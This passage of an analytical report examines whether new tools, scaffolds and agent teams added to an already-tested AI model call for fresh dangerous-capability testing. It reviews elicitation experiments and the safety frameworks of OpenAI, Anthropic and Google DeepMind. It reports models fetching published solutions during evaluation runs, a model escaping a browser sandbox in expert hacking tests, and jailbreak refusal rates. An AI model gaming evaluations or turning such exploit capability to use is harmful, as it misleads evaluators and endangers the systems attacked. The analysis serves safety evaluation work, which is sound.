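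The teams did better on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The gain was largest where single agents rarely succeeded. On one proof task, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 points out of 100, and the best team about 55. On the browser exercise, the best team scored about 17% higher than the best separate agent. A single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them, because agents in large teams tended to settle on the same solution.

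They explain these results with a simple formula. If *B* agents work in teams of *k*, the best score should be roughly

*μₖ* + *σₖ* √(2 ln(*B/k*))

where *μₖ* is the average score of a team of that size and *σₖ* is how much scores vary between teams. Working together raises the first term. Running more separate teams raises the second, because the scorer has more results to choose from. One team of 100 is a single result, so its second term is zero. One hundred separate agents have the largest choice but a low average. The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, and it correctly predicted whether teams would beat separate agents on 9 of the 12 tasks.

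*PACE* (2026) warns that comparing a team with one run of one agent mixes the benefit of coordination with the effect of extra attempts. Results from Wang and colleagues separate the two. On a machine learning task, one agent averaged 52.1 points, the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten averaged 79.0. About 17 points of the team's advantage over one agent therefore came from ten attempts, and about 10 came from sharing what the agents learned.

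Teams of agents don't always do better than a single agent. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) describes a team with fixed roles, including a planner, that only tied with a single agent, even when the researchers allowed it two to three times as much computing. The roles may be part of the reason. When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of assigning the work, teams did worse than separate agents on the three tasks whose results they describe, because the other agents had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it.

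Wang and colleagues' method also requires a reliable way to recognise the best result. Hacking often provides one, since an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, but many other dangerous tasks do not. The evidence is thin in places, with only 10 or 11 team runs per task and as few as one for some of the larger teams. Even so, Wang and colleagues caution that capability evaluations using only single agents may understate what teams can do.

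### Two experiments from 2024

Two older experiments are still useful because they separate effects that later work often combines. In the first, METR (2024) used 195 tasks in programming, research and reasoning to compare OpenAI's own improvements to GPT-4 with improvements to the scaffold. In a basic scaffold with a command line and a Python interpreter, the original GPT-4 completed about 5% of the tasks before OpenAI fine-tuned it, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and call tools, completed about 30%.

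METR then added web browsing, image input, file editing and better prompts. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once the model's developer has trained it well for this kind of work. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, it had left many obvious techniques untried, and the tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities.

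Google's security research team Project Zero found a much larger effect three months later. Meta had released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, and had concluded from the low scores that language models were unlikely to disrupt this field yet. Glazunov and Brand (2024) suspected that the test's design had lowered the scores, because it gave the model a program's source code and required an immediate answer, without letting it reason in writing or run the program. Their system, Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run scripts, use a debugger and check its answers.

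The table shows the results for one category of flaw, on a scale from 0 to 1. It separates the effect of the new system from the effect of extra attempts.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
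| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo's final score was 1.00, twenty times the 0.05 Meta had reported. Extra attempts alone explain little of that increase, since one attempt in Naptime scored far higher than twenty with the original prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved almost not at all with Naptime, partly because smaller models had trouble chaining several tool calls.

In a second category of flaw, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand then found that some of these exercises had an unintended easy solution. With that solution removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 in Naptime and 0.32 without it, given twenty attempts in each case. The gain was still substantial, but much smaller than twentyfold.

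At the time, Glazunov and Brand thought such systems needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work. Models have since improved. The UK AI Security Institute reports that their success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to about 50% in 2025, when it also tested the first model that could complete a task requiring expert experience. Basic evaluation scaffolds now normally let the model reason, run code and correct its mistakes, so the baseline already includes much of what Naptime added in 2024.

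### Why the gains differ

The quality of the baseline explains much of the variation. Naptime replaced a test that kept models from working sensibly, and found an enormous gain. The UK AI Security Institute improved a scaffold that already worked and gained 10 points. METR's 2026 experiment compared well-developed scaffolds and found no clear gain. A scaffold that looks adequate can still be a poor baseline. In 2024, METR tried two public scaffolds, and both did noticeably worse than its own basic one with the same model.

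The strength of the model has a less simple effect. A weak model may be unable to use a complicated scaffold, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo in Naptime. In Starace's experiment, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% on the easier questions in a scaffold that planned everything first, well below its score in the other scaffolds. A strong model may not need the help. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a stronger DeepSeek model, teams of agents added little on tasks that a single agent could do well, but still clearly helped on harder ones.

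The gain therefore depends on how difficult the task is for the model. Excluding faulty runs, Opus 4.7's scores differed between scaffolds by 3 points on Starace's easier questions and by 28 on the harder ones. A stronger model that needs less help with today's tasks may still gain as much as ever on tasks at the edge of its ability, which are often the ones that matter in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

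A tool can make an even larger difference when a task is impossible without it. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether agents could find and retrieve genetic sequences from online databases, which a model with no connection to those databases cannot do. Recent models succeeded when they had web search and specialist software, but they still struggled to complete the whole design task, partly because they assembled the sequences in the wrong order.

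A tool's effect depends on whether the agent could already do the job another way. Opus 5 performed almost as well without a command line because other tools could replace it. Web access is harder to replace. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution to the problem in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the internet. The downloads reveal little about the models' skill, but they show how much a browser can change a result when an agent lacks the information it needs.

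Fine-tuning on tool use can matter more than the tool itself. In METR's 2024 study, OpenAI's training of GPT-4 added about 26 points, while all of METR's work on the scaffold added 8. Such training may also make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold lost as much as 29 points on another. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could gain an advantage by training its models inside Claude Code. Liu and Han found no clear lead for Claude Code with Opus 5.5, so any such advantage was small on their tasks.

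### When to expect a large gain

Adding tools or scaffolding is likely to produce a large gain when the first test withheld something essential, such as the ability to run code or look up information the model does not know. A large gain is also likely when the test allowed only one short attempt at a task where success is easy to recognise, or when the developer fine-tunes the model for the new tools before launch. A small gain is more likely when the model already had a command line, a large budget and a scaffold that somebody had worked to improve, and the new product offers another way to do the same things.

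The agent in the invented example combines these cases. Its April test included a terminal, so control of a mouse and keyboard may add little on hacking tasks that an agent can complete by typing commands. It could add much more when the target program works only through windows and buttons. The browser's effect is harder to judge without knowing how many April failures came from missing information. If the October scaffold also ran several copies of the model as a team, the results of Wang and colleagues would suggest a further gain, especially on tasks that a single agent almost never completed.

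## Testing in advance for tools that come later

The gain from a tool depends heavily on what the first test left out, so a developer can prepare for later products when it first tests the model. It can test the model with the best tools and scaffold available and check that the result is far enough below the capability threshold to allow for later improvements. If it is, a browsing agent launched six months later needs no capability test of its own. This is the strongest argument against retesting, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both written parts of it into their safety frameworks.

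### The argument and its premises

Suppose *M* is the model's measured capability, *G* is the most that new tools and other enhancements will add before the next test, and *T* is the threshold. The argument has three premises:

1. The test measured what the model could do with the best enhancements available at the time.
2. Enhancements that appear before the next test will add no more than *G*.
3. *M* + *G* is less than *T*.

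If all three are true, no product that anyone builds on the model before the next test will reach the threshold. That includes scaffolds that attackers build, which a developer would miss if it tested only its own products.

Testing less often may also produce better tests. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year of its policy, it finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit because its teams were refining their elicitation. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. A developer that launches an agent every few weeks and tests each one from scratch could face the same time pressure, and repeated rushed tests can all miss the same ability.

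The developer in the invented example could not use this argument, because its April test included no browser. Suppose it had attached a browser and the best scaffold it could find, and the model had completed fifteen of the forty hacking tasks. The developer expects enhancements to add at most five tasks before the next full test, a year away. The total would then be at most twenty, below the warning level, *T*, of twenty-four. Over the following months the developer makes three additions without testing any of them.

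| Month | What the developer adds | Tasks gained | Tasks the model can now complete |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| April | Nothing (the original test) | – | 15 |
| October | An agent with a better scaffold | 4 | 19 |
| December | Several copies working as a team | 3 | 22 |
| February | Fine-tuning for computer control | 3 | 25 |

Each addition lets the model complete fewer than five more tasks, so each looks safe if the developer compares it only with the April result. Together they add ten, and the model passes the warning level in February. To avoid this, the developer would have to count every addition against the same margin. Adding up separate estimates would give only a rough total, so the developer would need to test the additions together to be sure.

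Sampling error could use up the margin even sooner. Fifteen successes in forty tasks give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 53%, or about twenty-one tasks at the upper end. The expected gain of five would raise that to twenty-six. A developer who wanted the margin to cover both measurement error and later tools would have rejected the argument in April, before launching anything.

### What the frameworks require of the first test

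OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a high standard for the first premise. Evaluations should approximate everything the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get out of the model. Testers therefore use the most capable system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". Their methods also depend on the access an attacker would have. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, for example, testers should also fine-tune the model, because attackers could.

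Even after all this work, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. A lower bound alone cannot show that a model is below a threshold. The developer also needs the second premise, a limit on how much the model might improve. OpenAI commits to account for this uncertainty, watch for new techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed, but it does not specify how much improvement to allow for.

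OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* describes running capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. The apparent conflict with this principle disappears if the upper bound applies only to the settings in the test. A model should do at least as well at maximum effort as at lower settings, but its score doesn't limit what a later tool could add.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), replaced in February 2026, required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" enhancements. Testers had to use a version without safety training and consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. They then had to informally forecast how much the results would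 improve with further training and elicitation before the next full round of testing.

If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Uncertainty about future gains was therefore a reason for stronger safeguards. In the policy, Anthropic acknowledged the drawback that it might spend a long time applying these safeguards to models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

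The policy defined "widely accessible" techniques as those available to a moderately resourced group, without much custom infrastructure or any confidential information. This definition suits an outside attacker better than the developer's own products. A company can use custom infrastructure and private knowledge of its model to build an agent that no outsider could build. Once the company sells that agent, anyone can use it. The policy also allowed for customers modifying the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products and for thieves stealing it. That allowance did not mention tools that Anthropic itself might add.

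The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months and promises significant effort to investigate the case for risk. Its main text has no equivalent of the earlier rules on elicitation and on leaving room for later gains. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Risk Reports go further than system cards by assessing the overall level of risk. A report could therefore discuss what new tools might add, but the policy no longer requires Anthropic to show that a model would stay below a threshold even with those tools.

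### Thresholds that already include tools

Some thresholds describe a model that already has tools. OpenAI's High level covers models that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and its Critical level covers models that create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a "tool-augmented model" can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In biology, a model can reach it by completing the whole process of making a biological threat once someone connects it to tools and equipment.

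For these thresholds, the definition counts a tool's contribution as part of the model's capability. Testers therefore have to attach suitable tools, and a later product with the same tools should add little that they have not already measured.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its model Astra. It restricted Astra's network and tool access during testing and paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security rules. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly required action when a capability could not be ruled out.

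OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by September 1 the company had concluded that Astra, "with the right tools and access," can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so the company built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

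Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI notes that the benchmark results reflect access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, rather than the model's default settings. Testing with this fuller access gives a better estimate of the model's capability than testing only what ordinary customers receive.

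OpenAI released Astra two days later and repeated the finding in its *Safety overview* (2026). Since Critical is the highest level in the 2025 framework, a better hacking tool can no longer move Astra into a higher cybersecurity category. Such a tool could still cause harm, but the question is now whether the strongest safeguards still work rather than whether the model needs them.

Including tools in a definition does not specify which tools testers should use. Testers can attach only tools that exist, and they may not have the best ones. The biological threshold depends heavily on laboratory equipment. A model could fail to complete a synthesis today because no available robot can carry out one of the steps, then reach the threshold when a better robot goes on sale, without any change to its weights. The original test could still have been correct for the equipment available then.

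Anthropic's 2026 policy also includes a threshold that depends partly on access. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. A sufficiently autonomous system could cross this threshold simply because a company gave it more access. A capability test before release cannot rule that out, so the developer would also have to predict how people will use the system.

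### How large a margin to leave

Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which a developer applies protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one it considers dangerous. It could do this by lowering either the success rate needed to pass a task or the number of tasks a model must pass to count as having a dangerous ability.

Their example was Anthropic's original 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and set the warning level at half the tasks. A comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online critique of the 2024 version, quotes a description of how Anthropic later applied this rule to five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. In the same discussion, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team explained that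 staff called such a warning level a "yellow line". Above it, they could no longer rule out that the model had reached the "red line", the threshold itself.

A lenient pass mark like this protects well against later tools that make a model more reliable. A model with a 10% chance of success on each of ten attempts will pass the task about 65% of the time, and even one with a 5% chance will pass about 40% of the time. If a better scaffold later raises the chance from 10% to 50%, the model will probably have passed the task already. But a model that cannot do the task at all without a browser will fail all ten attempts, so the lenient pass mark provides no margin.

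Another approach is to test for an easier ability that the model would need first. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company could rule out that a model had reached its thresholds for automated AI research by showing that the model could not yet complete a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours. The margin is the difference in difficulty between those tasks and a researcher's work. This is easier to explain than a percentage, but testers still have to give the model the tools normally used for such engineering work.

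Choosing a margin requires an estimate of *G*, and researchers do not know how to make a reliable one. Besides the problem of combining gains, Davidson and colleagues noted that nobody knew how quickly the best enhancements were improving, or whether there was a limit to how much they could add to a given model. Some techniques, such as taking the most common of many answers, might give a one-time gain, while others, such as teaching models to use more tools, could keep improving. If developers knew the limit, they could choose a margin that held indefinitely. Otherwise, they can only forecast how much the model will improve before the next test.

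Anthropic encountered this problem in the first year of its policy, which mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer". In one domain, it had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish that buffer. It could not confidently predict the buffer with the techniques it had, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions in future. That reasoning applies less well to tools, because a new tool can make a task possible all at once.

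If a sixfold margin is read as a multiple of training compute, it would cover about twenty months of improvement at the threefold yearly gain that Anthropic has informally estimated for post-training enhancements. But in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, several enhancements each exceeded a sixfold gain on some benchmarks, so a single enhancement could use up the whole margin at once. Given their limits, these estimates are a reason to doubt a sixfold margin, but not a sound basis for choosing another number.

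A developer may need a smaller margin if it can see what people are building. Davidson and colleagues suggested monitoring the text customers send to a model and receive from it, then restricting features or frequency of use if someone began developing a dangerous enhancement. This works only if the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer can recognise a dangerous scaffold from fragments of its traffic. Once the developer releases the weights or someone steals them, the margin has to cover everything people might add.

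### When the first test is too weak

The first premise can fail because testers did not bring out the model's full ability. Anthropic's review of its first year gives a documented case. Some of its evaluations lacked two basic techniques: chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several answers. Anthropic and one of its employees described the consequences in noticeably different ways:

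- Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mentions evaluations where testers might have obtained "slightly better model performance".
- The more detailed account by Anthropic puts the risk of substantial under-elicitation at low.
- In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the member of the Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" but argued that the models were far enough from the thresholds for this not to matter.

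The employee's version is the most useful because it separates the quality of the test from the safety of the decision. The first premise was false, but the conclusion could still be true if the margin was wide enough. This is a legitimate defence and a good reason to have a margin. But Anthropic estimated the distance to the threshold partly from the same tests, so if better elicitation would have raised the scores, the distance was smaller than it looked.

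The missing techniques could have made a considerable difference. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning and choosing among many answers each gave more than a sixfold gain on some benchmarks, although the gain from step-by-step reasoning was smaller with newer models. These results suggest that a developer cannot treat missing elicitation as a small error without measuring it, but they don't establish what Anthropic's evaluations would have found. Anthropic responded by tracking gaps in elicitation systematically.

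Outside testers can check the developer's own elicitation. SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release using benchmarks and open-ended manual exploration. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of the method. This arrangement combines the developer's knowledge of its model with the judgement of outsiders, but it cannot show what the model would do with tools that neither organisation has.

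The company's product team may also have a better scaffold than its safety testers do. OpenAI's requirement to use the best scaffolds available would close this gap if "available" includes unreleased products, but a team could read it as meaning only public ones. The experiments on scaffolding suggest that the difference is sometimes small, but even a small difference can matter near a threshold. A gain like the one the UK AI Security Institute achieved on hacking tasks would use up almost half of the developer's nine-task margin.

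Testers cannot test a model with a tool that does not exist yet, so they depend entirely on the forecast in the second premise. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic forecast improvements in widely available elicitation and the model's performance on the same tasks in the next round of testing. It described these forecasts as informal and hoped to improve them until it could rely on them for judgements about risk. A developer could work towards this by retesting an old model as new tools appear and comparing each result with its forecast. After several rounds, it would know how often the actual gain had exceeded *G*, and by how much.

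### The case for testing the most capable version

Critics, including a former OpenAI employee in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, argue that developers don't test versions of a model that they could already build. The essay concerns task-specific versions, which a company would train to find out how far a model can go in a dangerous area such as designing a new biological weapon. The author argues that a company will underestimate the risk if it tests only the general version.

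When the essay was written, only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions of its models. The author praised that commitment but found limited evidence in OpenAI's published reports that the company was honoring it. One commenter recalled that when their team was helping start dangerous-capability testing in 2022, everyone agreed that fine-tuning would eventually be part of it. Almost three years later, the commenter was disappointed that task-specific fine-tuning was still not the norm.

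Another commenter pointed out that when a company releases a model, the most capable version of that model does not yet exist, because people will go on building better scaffolds. Someone agreed in reply but added that companies sometimes have specialised versions internally and do not appear to test those either. A developer needs a safety margin for versions that nobody can build yet, but it can test the specialised versions it already has.

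The criticism matters for added tools because developers often fine-tune a model to use them. METR's 2024 study of GPT-4 suggests that such training can add more capability than the tools and scaffold do. If a company finishes its original evaluation and then trains the model to operate a computer, it may create a substantially more capable version. Calling the product a new interface to an existing model would be misleading in that case.

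Developers have two main replies. The first is that a test should match what attackers can realistically do. OpenAI says fine-tuning is called for when a model's weights are released, since anyone could then train the model further. It has considered such attackers for gpt-oss, whose weights can be downloaded, including some who would remove the model's refusals and others who would also train it in a dangerous field. Attackers have fewer options with a model that customers can reach only through OpenAI's servers, so testing a specially trained version may exaggerate the risk.

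This reply is reasonable for versions that only an attacker would want to build, but it does not cover versions that the developer trains and sells. If OpenAI fine-tunes a hosted model to browse the web, a customer gets the benefit without needing the weights or any skill in training. The most capable version that a realistic attacker can use may then be the developer's own product.

The second reply is that the model is too far below the threshold for a stronger version to reach it. Anthropic relied on this in 2024, when it judged that all its models were still well short of needing stronger safeguards. This argument has become harder to use as models have improved. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement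 than it wanted. This leaves a much smaller margin below the threshold for gains from untested tools.

OpenAI released its first model with High cybersecurity capability in February 2026 and its first Critical one in September. Once a model passes a threshold, the case for a new product built on it has to rest on safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That result supports releasing Astra in the settings OpenAI tested, but it may not hold for a new agent built on the model.

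A new tool can also remove a safeguard. One possible argument OpenAI lists for releasing a capable model is that the system cannot cause harm because it lacks the channels or permissions to act. A developer might rely on that claim for a chat assistant. If the developer later connects the assistant to a browser and a user's email, the claim may immediately become false, even if the original capability test used better tools than the product does.

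## Reassessment triggered by measured progress or elapsed time

A safety margin has to cover the gains a developer expects before it next tests a model, so a safety framework also needs a rule for when to test again. Some rules require a new test once a model scores far enough above the last one the developer tested in full, and others require tests at scheduled intervals. Neither kind requires anyone to decide that a particular new tool matters. But a tool can arrive between review dates, or improve a model mainly in an area that the measurement barely covers.

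### Anthropic's two triggers before 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set an interval of three months between rounds of testing. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes two stages of testing. In a preliminary assessment, Anthropic checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. If not, the model needed no further testing. If so, Anthropic aimed to complete a comprehensive assessment and reach a decision within about a month. A model counted as notably more capable if it met either of these conditions:

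- On automated tests in risk-relevant domains, it had improved by the equivalent of at least four times the effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy inside the company, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

These rules applied to existing models as well as new ones, so a model could come due for testing even if its weights hadn't changed. A footnote gave better prompting and agent scaffolding as examples of the elicitation methods, and linked to the survey of post-training enhancements by Davidson and colleagues. Anthropic therefore meant gains from scaffolding to trigger reassessment. It used elapsed months as a proxy for those gains because it had no metric for their size, and it described the search for one as ongoing research.

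### Would a browser have counted as a fourfold gain?

Anthropic's definition of effective compute resembles the compute-equivalent gain. An increase of *K* means that a model performs as well as the baseline model would with *K* times the training compute. This resemblance suggests comparing published gains from tools with the limit of four. Davidson and colleagues estimated that better training in how to use a browser gave WebGPT a gain of about 13. On this comparison, that enhancement alone seems to call for a comprehensive assessment, because the gain is more than three times the limit.

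But the thirteenfold figure for WebGPT comes from a single question-answering task, whereas Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on a weighted combination of datasets in areas such as coding and science. Suppose that scores on every dataset rise by the same number of points each time training compute doubles. WebGPT's thirteenfold gain is about 3.7 doublings, and the fourfold gain the rule required is two. If the browser helps this much on datasets with a fifth of the total weight and not at all on the others, the combined score rises as much as it would from 0.74 doublings, which is an effective compute gain of about 1.7-fold. To reach fourfold, the browser would have to help this much on datasets with about 54% of the weight.

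Averaging is good at detecting when a model has improved at most things, but it is less suited to tools, whose gains are often narrow. A developer could measure a combined gain of 1.7 and stop testing, even though adding a browser had removed an attacker's only bottleneck.

Adding a browser might not have changed a model's measured effective compute, because Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining, the main stage of training, which ends before a developer turns the model into an agent. In practice, the elapsed-time trigger had to cover most tools. Anthropic also called its method for measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the method.

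How well it did so depends on whether improvement is steady or sudden. If post-training enhancements add a threefold gain each year, as Anthropic has informally estimated, six months brings about a 1.7-fold gain, and a fourfold gain takes about 15 months. The calendar trigger was much stricter than the compute trigger at that pace, but much weaker for a sudden improvement. A company that launched a browsing agent a week after a comprehensive assessment could wait almost six months before testing it again, however much the browser added to its capabilities, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer intervened.

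In the invented example, the October launch came just as a six-month interval would have ended. If the developer had launched the same agent in May, customers could have used it for five months before a new test was due.

### Risk Reports since February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced these rules in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July, was still the newest version on Anthropic's policy page as of the page's December 2 update. It no longer contains the fourfold rule or a fixed interval for repeating capability tests. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its publicly deployed models, and some internal ones, as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication.

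An old model stays in scope for as long as it is on the market, so elapsed time still triggers a new risk assessment, though not necessarily new testing. The report must document evaluations and other evidence for each model, but Anthropic can use earlier results and analyse similar models together. In the misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the section on models other than Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" takes up about one page. That is enough space to argue that older models are less dangerous than the newest ones, but not to analyse what new tools have added to each older model.

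#### The extra analysis between reports

Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of any model it publicly deploys that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". The relevant earlier analyses cover chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Cyberattacks are not on this list, though Anthropic reports tests of hacking ability in its system cards.

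Some launches clearly call for such an analysis. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview showed a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over the company's previous frontier model. It also wrote a risk report on whether the model might take harmful actions on its own.

The rule compares one deployed model with others, so it is harder to apply to a new tool on an old model. If "model" means the weights, the October agent is the April model, which the developer has already analysed. If "model" can include the tools around the weights, the agent would need a new analysis only if it were significantly more capable than every model the developer had analysed, including any newer and stronger ones. An old model that matched the company's best once it had a browser would not qualify. On either reading, a new tool would rarely require an extra analysis.

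Added tools can more easily trigger a new analysis under Anthropic's rule for models it uses internally. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed. Because this test concerns risk rather than capability, and risk depends partly on access, giving an internal agent control over important systems could plausibly meet it. Risk Reports must also include any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The policy has no similar condition based on how a model is used for customer products.

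A tool that weakens a safeguard falls under another commitment. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises to keep its practice consistent with that description or to track and report noteworthy deviations. Suppose a report relied on a filter for conversation text, and a new agent then worked mostly from screenshots that the filter could not read. If that change were noteworthy, Anthropic would have to report it, but generally in the next Risk Report, after customers already had the agent. Anthropic also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. This is a good reason to test the safeguards before launch, but the commitment does not specify a test.

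#### What can launch between reports

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 nine days after the August Risk Report's coverage date of July 15, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports gains over Opus 4.8 in computer use, coding and long tasks, but the company judged Opus 5 "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which was already on the market. On that judgement, Opus 5 did not need an extra analysis. Even a large improvement in computer use could have left this unchanged because the comparison was with the best model overall, a weakness the old fourfold rule shared.

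Anthropic still ran dangerous-capability evaluations on Opus 5, because it publishes a system card with every model release. According to the card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses system cards to consider how a new model changes the conclusions of the latest Risk Report, and publishes Risk Reports on a separate schedule. For models that do not push the frontier, the company may skip the most laborious tests, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people. This arrangement covers new models well, but adding a tool to an existing model is not a model release, so it triggers neither a system card nor a Risk Report.

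A product launched just after a coverage date would miss the report published up to a month later, and the next report might come six months after that. A product launched on July 16, 2026, might therefore not be covered until February 2027. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in version 3.4 so that its staff would not have to add very recent changes to a report at short notice. Zvi Mowshowitz comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like "quite a while".

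### Google DeepMind's check after further training

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, also used intervals of compute and time. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the newest version the company lists, sets no fixed interval for repeating a capability assessment. Instead, the company decides whether a later version of a model has changed enough to need one.

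Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. When it trains the model further, it compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed. It considers factors such as the model's size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and it may also run short automated versions of its dangerous-capability tests. The new version needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google DeepMind believes this could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

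Giving a model control of a computer could meet both conditions, especially if Google DeepMind had accepted the risk partly because the model could not act on its own. The company typically checks for this when it completes a post-training run, which is further training after the main one. Fine-tuning a model to operate a computer would therefore prompt a check. This matters because METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 suggests that fine-tuning for tool use can add more capability than the tools themselves. But a new scaffold alone involves no training run, so it would not prompt the usual check. The word "typically" leaves room for checks at other times, but the framework does not say when a new tool would call for one.

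Google DeepMind tries to cover such tools in the original test by using suitable scaffolding and enough computing power to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model. It also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical capability level, so that it has a warning if a model might reach that level before the next assessment. It may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress is faster than its safety margin allows for.

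Google DeepMind can also adjust an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but it means that a warning leads to stronger safeguards only if the company considers it justified. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new version an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

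Google DeepMind expects any AI-driven acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone." If that is right, the company could approach its critical level by building better systems around a model it has already tested, without a new training run to trigger a reassessment. The framework partly allows for this by letting assessors use evidence of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The company has no such direct evidence for weapons or cyberattacks, where attackers may build the best systems.

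The table compares how each policy would treat a tool that a developer adds without changing the model's weights.

| Policy | What can start a new assessment | Effect of a new tool on an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | A fourfold gain in effective compute, six months of accumulated enhancements, or a decision by the Responsible Scaling Officer | Usually none at launch, but full testing comes due within six months of the last round |
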